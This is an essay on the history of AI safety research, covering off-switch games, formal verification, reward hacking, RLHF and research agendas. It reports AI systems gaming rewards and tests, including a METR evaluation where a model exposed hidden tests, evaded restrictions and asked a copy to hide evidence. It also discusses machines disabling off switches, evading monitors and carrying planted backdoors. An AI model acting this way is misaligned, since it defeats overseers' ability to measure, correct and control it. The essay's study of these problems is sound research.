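The long-term problem concerns machines that pick the actions that best complete a task. Such a machine would have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it didn't fear death. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same holds for nearly any other task. Money, information and freedom of action are also useful for most tasks, so a capable system may try to acquire them whatever its purpose. Russell and colleagues suggest studying goals limited in scope, and whether a system that gives little weight to the distant future would have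 less reason to accumulate resources.

A corrigible system does not resist when people correct it, repurpose it or shut it down. It should also do its job normally the rest of the time, and doing both is hard. In 2015 Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off and otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best result was a machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. An indifferent machine has no reason to protect its off switch, even from a minor accident.

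Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a robot whose goal is whatever the human values, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

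| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot needs no separate rule about obedience, since her decision gives it information about whether the action is good. Even if the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The argument depends on the link between the switch and her interests. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

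Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e = 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong, and the match is no accident. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting gains from waiting only as long as the human errs less often than the robot would. If the robot is 99% sure, a human who errs 2% of the time is already too unreliable to consult. This is the main weakness of the approach, because a robot that keeps learning about someone's preferences becomes more certain of them, and its reason to leave the switch alone shrinks.

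The constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. Someone who errs 40% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err less than 2% of the time when they are 100. That is reassuring if people are careful with important decisions, but it does not fit someone who cannot understand the decision at all, such as the paper's example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejected the model's assumptions as typically unrealistic. It solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

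A designer also can't fix the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything, because the robot would then be safe to switch off but of little use. The loss of usefulness would grow with the number of actions it had to choose among. The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the human wants. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide whether to act.

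Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

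| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person stops it on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. But if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person, with an assistant that shares her interests completely, does better if it sometimes acts without asking her. The assistant could fix this by telling her everything it has observed, since she could then safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made the assistant defer less.

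All these results come from small mathematical games with a single decision, and none tested a trained AI system. The results show when a machine has reason to accept correction, but researchers have not yet designed one that keeps deferring to people who know less than it does. The systems where corrigibility matters most would probably know more than their overseers.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

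In 2024 Russell and Tegmark, two of the agenda's three authors, joined Dalrymple, Bengio and 13 others in arguing that developers should have to prove dangerous AI systems safe. They call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It uses a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model, or at least bounds the chance that it does not. The proof has the same form as the 2015 theorem, with the world model as φ and the safety specification as ψ, but on a far larger scale.

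They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss a failure, and a system might detect the test and behave well only while it lasts. They compare AI with bridge-building. By their account, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Some guarantees are more ambitious than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model fully audited by human experts is at level 3, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics is at level 4. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. It is fairly easy to formalise "the robot arm never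 hits a person", but much harder to formalise "the chatbot never gives harmful advice", because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the public should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, which returns to the ethical questions raised in 2015.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand, so the guarantee covers a long period only if the model is extremely accurate. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated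 plans in the real world would itself need a good model of it, so if an AI is dangerous enough to worry about, good models must be possible. This is a fair argument that such models can exist, but people might not be able to read or check the AI's model.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that people can prove things about symbols but never about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis he cites, software accounts for only around 20% of the risk. He is even more doubtful about biology. He argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion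 cells for years, whereas in 2022 a leading team simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

A reader objected beneath the essay that nobody had proposed simulating bodies. One of the actual proposals is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no model of the human body. The reader is right about this proposal, but its narrower guarantee also gives less protection, because it would not cover a new virus that isn't on any list. Dickson's argument is strongest against a general guarantee of harmlessness.

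Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that any guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. A sound model can imply that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without specifying what the temperature will be. Operators can add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler, safer controller if they diverge. They can also limit the guarantee to a short period and require a new proof before the system continues. For handling uncertainty, she mentions infra-Bayesian probability, one of the few products of research on the logical foundations of agency that have found a use elsewhere.

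People still disagree about whether a sound model can also be informative. A model that allows for every way people might react to a piece of advice has to allow for terrible reactions too, and then either the proof fails or the AI isn't allowed to say anything. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She concedes that this approximation has no certified error bound, so the example shows that rough models can work well, but not that anyone can prove they will.

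In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds was as sceptical as Dickson about biology. He broadly favoured using AI to write formally verified software, but did not think it could replace other work on AI safety.

The largest practical attempt has since moved towards verified software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In 2024 the programme aimed to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving faster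 than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills.

ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann later took over as director, and in her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme was based partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that now link water systems, power grids and air traffic control.

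ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. It did not concede that proofs about the physical world are impossible, and it still funds theory for modelling physical systems. Other researchers are also pursuing the larger aim. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings and build a simplified, checkable version of it as they go. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction. But the programme's first test will be in the field where verification had already succeeded by 2015. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

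AI may greatly reduce the effort this kind of work takes, because proofs are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. An AI system can search for a proof and a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. This check does not show whether the specification is right. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme's money goes to tools that help people examine them.

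## 2015 to 2017: the first grants and five problems in machine learning

According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, nobody had offered grants specifically for mainstream academic research on AI safety before 2015. The open letter led to the first offer of such grants within days.

### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January 2015, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme that the Future of Life Institute would run, with most of the money for technical work. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The letter's signatures therefore contributed to his decision to fund the research, whatever each signatory meant by signing.

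About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Sixteen reviewers judged the proposals, and on 1 July the Institute announced 37 winners. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the programme paid out about one dollar for every fifteen requested. The annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, although the grants it lists add up to about $6.7 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. These are some of the grants:

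| Recipient | Subject | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning machines with human values | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when a situation is new to them | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
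| Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax and subsidy policy in an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Human oversight of autonomous systems | $50,000 |

About 60% of the money went to computer science, by a rough count from the project titles. The rest paid for policy, economics, ethics, forecasting, and a few workshops and courses. Apart from the one to Bostrom's centre, the grants were small, and the median research project received about $130,000. Grace (2015) explains in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310, with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

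About 300 individuals and groups applied, which is some evidence that the research was feasible, because they could name something they wanted to try. It is weaker evidence that they thought the subject was important, because academics need grants and can describe projects they already had in mind as safety research.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the total because it thought Musk's share, capped at $6 million for this round, would leave good proposals unfunded. Its staff thought the biggest risk was that the research "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully". They also noticed that deep learning, by then the most successful branch of AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. They suspected the process was partly to blame, because the Institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading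 institutions dropped out between rounds. Dario Amodei, a deep-learning researcher who helped Open Philanthropy read the applications, published his own list of problems a year later.

### Two ideas of tractable work

The programme funded both sides of a dispute about method. MIRI set out to build toy models and formal foundations for machines that did not yet exist, much as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before spaceflight. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, received $196,650. In their project summary, its researchers dismissed mathematical proofs about idealised machines as "not proving much at all". They wanted a self-improving system to make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that experience supported.

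Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, give MIRI's argument for starting with theory. In their example, a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, was given the task of making an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had thought of that solution, and the algorithm couldn't have found it in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a machine smarter than its makers could surprise them however much they tested it, so people also need to understand precisely why it should work.

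Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model for this understanding. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow necessarily and a chess player's moves do not. Claude Shannon refuted him in 1950 by describing chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search, so Shannon's description did not by itself produce a good player, but it gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge whether a practical shortcut would work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted someone to provide such concepts for general intelligence.

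One of their open problems concerns a machine meant to produce as much diamond as possible. Its designer defines diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, but the machine may come to model the world in terms of quantum physics, where atoms are not basic objects. The designer then needs a general method for identifying diamond in a model that nobody wrote with diamonds in mind. Another problem concerns a program that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects, even though the copy is certain to make the same choice.

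Soares and Fallenstein call such problems tractable because a mathematician can state them and start work today. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted tractable problems to be "ready for experimentation today" on existing learning systems. The six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, mention the same oscillator, but as one case of a fault that researchers could deliberately cause and study. They thought arguments about superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and described MIRI's work as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning.

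Amodei and colleagues study accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. They trace accidents to three sources. The designer may choose the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects and reward hacking. She may choose a good objective, but checking it often takes too many resources, a problem called scalable oversight. The harm may also come from the learning process even when the objective is fine, through unsafe exploration or a change in the system's surroundings. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office.

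Some of the Institute's grant holders were already working on parts of this list. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington was studying harmful side effects, Dietterich was studying unfamiliar situations, and Christiano's grant helped support him while he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper's main contribution was to connect these topics to deep learning and propose an experiment for each. Ng had said he did not know how to work productively on preventing AI from turning evil, but a graduate student could now begin most of these experiments with a simulator and a standard learning algorithm.

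### Reward hacking

The designer of a reinforcement-learning system usually cannot measure what she wants, so she rewards something she can measure. If she rewards an office-cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If she rewards it for using bleach, because cleaner offices use more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues relate the second case to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They expected the problem to get worse as systems became more capable, because a more capable system has more strategies available and is more likely to have one that exploits a flaw in the reward.

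Their proposed experiment uses a "delusion box", a device in a simulated world that lets the system distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be succeeding. Researchers would build worlds where such distortions are naturally possible, for instance by altering the light near a camera, and look for learning methods that still pursue the real goal. Amodei and colleagues also suggest partial remedies. Capping the reward would make extreme strategies unattractive, but would not stop a robot from closing its eyes. A "trip wire" is a deliberate weakness that alerts people if the system exploits it, although a very capable system might recognise the trap.

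Within six months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Amodei, gave a real example. It describes training a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly but earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circuit so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, without needing to finish the course.

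The score was a "shaping reward", which rewards steps along the way rather than the final result. DeepMind (2020) notes that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they have a particular mathematical form, called potential-based. In a simple case of that form, the boat would earn a point for every metre it moved closer to the finish and lose a point for every metre it moved away. A boat that circled back to where it started would earn nothing overall. This remedy works for a race, where the designer can measure progress, but nobody has a comparable formula for progress towards a good legal brief or a well-designed program.

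Later researchers have tried to specify more precisely when a measure will fail. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) starts from a reference range of behaviour in which the measure is a reasonable guide to the real goal. Reward hacking occurs when a system pursues the measure beyond that range and does worse at the goal. Laidlaw proposes rewarding the system for a high score while keeping it close to the reference behaviour, and reports that this beats existing methods in realistic simulations. But a system held close to familiar behaviour will probably also miss some better, unfamiliar solutions.

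### What cheating does to a measurement

By 2026, reward hacking had become serious enough to spoil an important test of a leading model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

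GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment, or of strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code containing the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

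| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours, and it solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, so the model's horizon is probably below 20 hours. Counting it as success gives 80%, which puts the horizon well above 20 hours. If METR leaves out the five tasks, the rate is 60%, but from half as many tasks. In the real test, leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours,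 is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gives a figure of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, or too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. The figure of 270 hours is an even weaker measure of useful work, since an employer who needs a program written gains nothing from a model that finds the answer key. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, and it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

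METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on judgement and OpenAI's own figures in place of the independent measurement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

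Anyone watching the boat could see that it was not racing, but METR had to look for cheating inside submitted programs, and its results depended on how much it found. Amodei and colleagues had expected reward hacking to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex, and on this evidence they were right. Reward hacking has also made it harder to trust the capability tests that companies and governments use to decide how dangerous a model is.

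### Negative side effects

If the office robot's only goal is to move a box across the room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but she would also need penalties for short-circuiting a socket, damaging a wall, and any other harm she might not think of. An objective that covers only one part of the world assigns no value to the rest, so the robot will do great damage there for a tiny gain at its task.

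Amodei and colleagues considered whether a designer could penalise change in general. The simplest version penalises any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot will try to stop people from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box, because letting go could cause serious damage.

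Another option is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, a standard measure of influence, roughly counts how many distinguishable outcomes the robot could bring about. By this measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The robot also scores very high if someone writes down everything it does, even if nobody ever reads the notes. To reduce its influence, the robot might even smash a vase now so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later.

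In the proposed experiment, a system has to move a block past many vases in a simple simulated world. The vases would be in new positions each time, so that the system could not memorise a safe route, and nobody would tell it to avoid them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) soon provided small test worlds for this and other safety problems, including reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. With some tuning, two standard learning algorithms learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they failed where that reward differed from what the designer wanted. This was expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling such differences. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports some success with inverse reward design, in which the system treats its stated reward as an incomplete description of what people want.

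A language model trained on millions of pages of human writing has already learned that people dislike broken vases, so a designer no longer has to define "change to the environment" from scratch. But a model that has learned about a limit may still violate it. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around restrictions. The hard part with such models is probably getting them to act on what they have learned, which the 2016 proposals hardly discuss.

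### Scalable oversight and learning from comparisons

An owner who spent several hours inspecting an office might be the best judge of whether a robot had cleaned it, but no owner will do that for thousands of training attempts. The designer has to use quicker checks, such as whether the owner looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. These checks are imperfect, and the robot can pass them by pushing the mess under a rug.

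Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the system its true reward only occasionally and letting it learn which readily available signals predict that reward. Their simplest proposed experiment would test whether a system that sees its reward in a random 10% of attempts can learn to balance a pole almost as fast as one that sees every reward. The next step would be Atari video games, where the system could choose when to request its score.

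A year later, two of the six authors, Christiano and Amodei, helped try a version of this with real people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them any score. A person watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to assign rewards that agreed with these choices. The system then trained on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare new clips.

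The predictor adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, it estimates that a person will prefer A with probability

exp(R_A) ÷ (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. If the person prefers B, training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make careless mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

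People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's activity. The researchers used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. Across all the experiments with real people, each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The contractors who made the comparisons received one or two sentences of instruction. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be very hard to demonstrate and for which nobody had written a reward. This took about 900 comparisons, or about an hour's work at the contractors' usual three to five seconds per answer.

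The experiment also provided early evidence that learning a reward from people does not remove reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues found that people had to keep comparing new clips during training, because otherwise the system could exploit weaknesses in the reward predictor.

RLHF for chat models works the same way, except that people compare two written answers to the same question instead of two clips. OpenAI researchers first used comparisons to adjust language models in 2019. In 2022 they applied the method to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT, released that November. Few safety experiments have had such large commercial consequences. The method's history is the best evidence from the period that researchers in 2015 could do useful work without knowing what future systems would look like, since it came from work on simulated robots and ended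 up being used mainly for conversation. RLHF also made language models much more useful, so it helped speed up the progress that worried many safety researchers.

Comparisons make oversight less work, but they do not help a person who cannot tell which answer is better. They suit a task like a backflip, which anyone can recognise in two seconds, but hardly anyone can spot a subtle flaw in a program that would take an expert 11 hours to write. Developers now try to address this problem partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR praises OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol to make its chain of thought look good, since such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. Even so, in one of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

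METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because the model might have learned to evade the monitors. Scalable oversight is therefore still unsolved in its original sense. People can supervise far more activity than they could in 2016, but they can't be sure a model is behaving well when the monitors find nothing wrong.

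### Safe exploration

A learning system has to try actions before it knows what they will do. The office robot should experiment with different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Many standard methods explore by picking actions at random or by assuming that untried actions are good. Although this is harmless in a video game, it is dangerous when the system is flying a helicopter.

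Engineers can program a helicopter to climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when the possible disasters are few and known, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a power grid. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a system could explore mostly in simulation, or only where people can undo any mistake. They propose an experiment with a varied set of simulated worlds in which careless systems come to harm, but the dangers follow enough of a pattern for a careful system to predict them.

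"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the problem of safe exploration with a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Language models learn most of what they know from text, which is like buying the book, and developers then usually let them practise on computers cut off from the outside world. This makes much of the problem less urgent, but only while the isolation holds. GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited bugs in METR's test environment, and the same skill could help a model escape a badly built training environment.

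### Distributional shift

A speech-recognition system trained on clear recordings will make many mistakes on a noisy street, and it will often be highly confident in its wrong answers, so people don't know which ones to check. A cleaning robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog. Amodei and colleagues want a system to perform well in new conditions and, when it can't, to recognise this and ask for help or act cautiously.

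One statistical approach gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. If p₀(x) is how common an input x is in training and p*(x) how common it is in use, each example gets the weight

p*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 training recordings are noisy, but half of the speech the system will process is. Each noisy recording then gets a weight of 50, so 100 recordings determine half of the estimate of how well the system will perform. If the training set contains no noisy recordings, the method fails completely. It also assumes that the same sound always means the same words in both settings, and nobody can test this without correct transcripts from the new setting.

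The proposed experiment is to train a speech system on standard recordings and test it on noisy and accented speech. The system's confidence should be accurate even if it transcribes this speech poorly, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns 80% confidence.

The difference between a test and real use is also a distributional shift, and language models have made it harder to handle. The speech systems of 2016 failed because they did not detect that conditions had changed. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment it was in, which makes it more plausible that a model could behave well only during tests. Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that testing would not be enough for very capable systems, and they were probably right, although Amodei and colleagues' experimental approach has produced the more useful methods so far.

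### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. The principles call for funding for research on beneficial AI, and for developers to cooperate so that competition does not lead them to neglect safety. The 90% threshold shows agreement more clearly than a count of signatures does, but only among people who had accepted an invitation to discuss beneficial AI. The principles set no funding amounts, deadlines or penalties, which probably made them easier to support.

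## 2020 to 2024: language models change the agendas and the warnings

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or write programs. Unlike the office robot in the 2016 problems, which has one owner and one job, an LLM has millions of users and no fixed job, and its makers may not know what it can do. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that OpenAI's GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as its makers enlarged it, although they had not explicitly trained it to. Designers who cannot list a system's abilities cannot list the ways it might go wrong, so researchers drew up new agendas between 2020 and 2024. From 2023, some of them also called for measures that went well beyond research.

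### Several people and several systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked which technical research could reduce the risk of human extinction. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed this risk openly and at length. They thought the AI of 2020 was too limited to pose this risk, and they did not argue that extinction was likely.

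Critch and Krueger start from "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop, even if everyone agreed to try. Such a system need not outthink people at everything, just as a virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. They argue that most large changes to the Earth would be fatal to humanity, because people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, whereas machines can work on Mars. This treats the changes almost as if they were random, although engineers design systems deliberately. Critch and Krueger accept that careful design would lower the risk, but they do not estimate by how much.

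Their most useful addition is simpler. They sort 29 research directions by how many people are delegating a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to (the examples below are not theirs):

| People and systems | Example | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | A traveller asks an assistant to book a flight | 12 |
| One person, several systems | A shopkeeper has one program set prices and another order stock | 8 |
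| Several people, one system | A hospital board oversees a system that allocates beds | 5 |
| Several people, several systems | Competing banks run trading programs in the same market | 4 |

In each case, people need to understand what a system will do, tell it what they want, and stop it if both of these fail. Much of the earlier technical work concerned only the top row. The off-switch game, for instance, has one human and one robot.

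Critch and Krueger doubt that the top row would last. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will want a share of control, and the owner or a rival will make more systems like it. They call this the multiplicity thesis. An optimist could reply that people will manage the result through ordinary politics, as they did in 1987 when countries agreed to ban gases that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. A pessimist could point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs made the American stock market suddenly collapse. Critch and Krueger don't pick a side, but recommend working out technical solutions before anyone needs them.

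Critch and Krueger discuss the possible bad side effects of every research direction, which computer scientists rarely did. Suppose a committee oversees a powerful system and one member wants to shut it down. She may keep quiet if the system could learn of her proposal and make shutdown harder, so one direction is to keep the committee's discussions private from the system. The next direction, almost the opposite, is to build systems that can predict how the committee would reason, so that they could fill the gaps in vague instructions. Critch and Krueger warn that such predictions would also make the members easier to manipulate.

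### Monitoring and systemic safety

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the work into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness and alignment largely continue the 2016 list, but much of the rest is new. Monitoring means detecting hazards, and systemic safety means using machine learning to make the settings where AI systems operate less dangerous.

Like Critch and Krueger, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the flash crash, but they treat it as a rare event that a robust system should survive. The two diagnoses lead to different research. Researchers need harder tests for single programs if the fault lay in each program, but they have to test many programs together if it lay in how the programs reacted to each other.

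Even everyday objects can produce rare cases. A self-driving car must obey a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. On deliberate attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues thought researchers had concentrated too much on a simplified case. In that case, an attacker changes an input x, such as an image, to x + δ, and the change must be small:

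‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. A malware writer has no reason to respect this limit, because the program doesn't have to resemble a harmless one as long as it gets past the detector.

Monitoring includes searching models for hidden flaws and abilities. An attacker who plants a few false examples in the training data could teach a face-recognition system to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Models also have unplanned abilities. Users of one image generator found after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest hiding known flaws in models to test detection methods. They also anticipated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Their example is simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" under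 observation and behaved differently afterwards.

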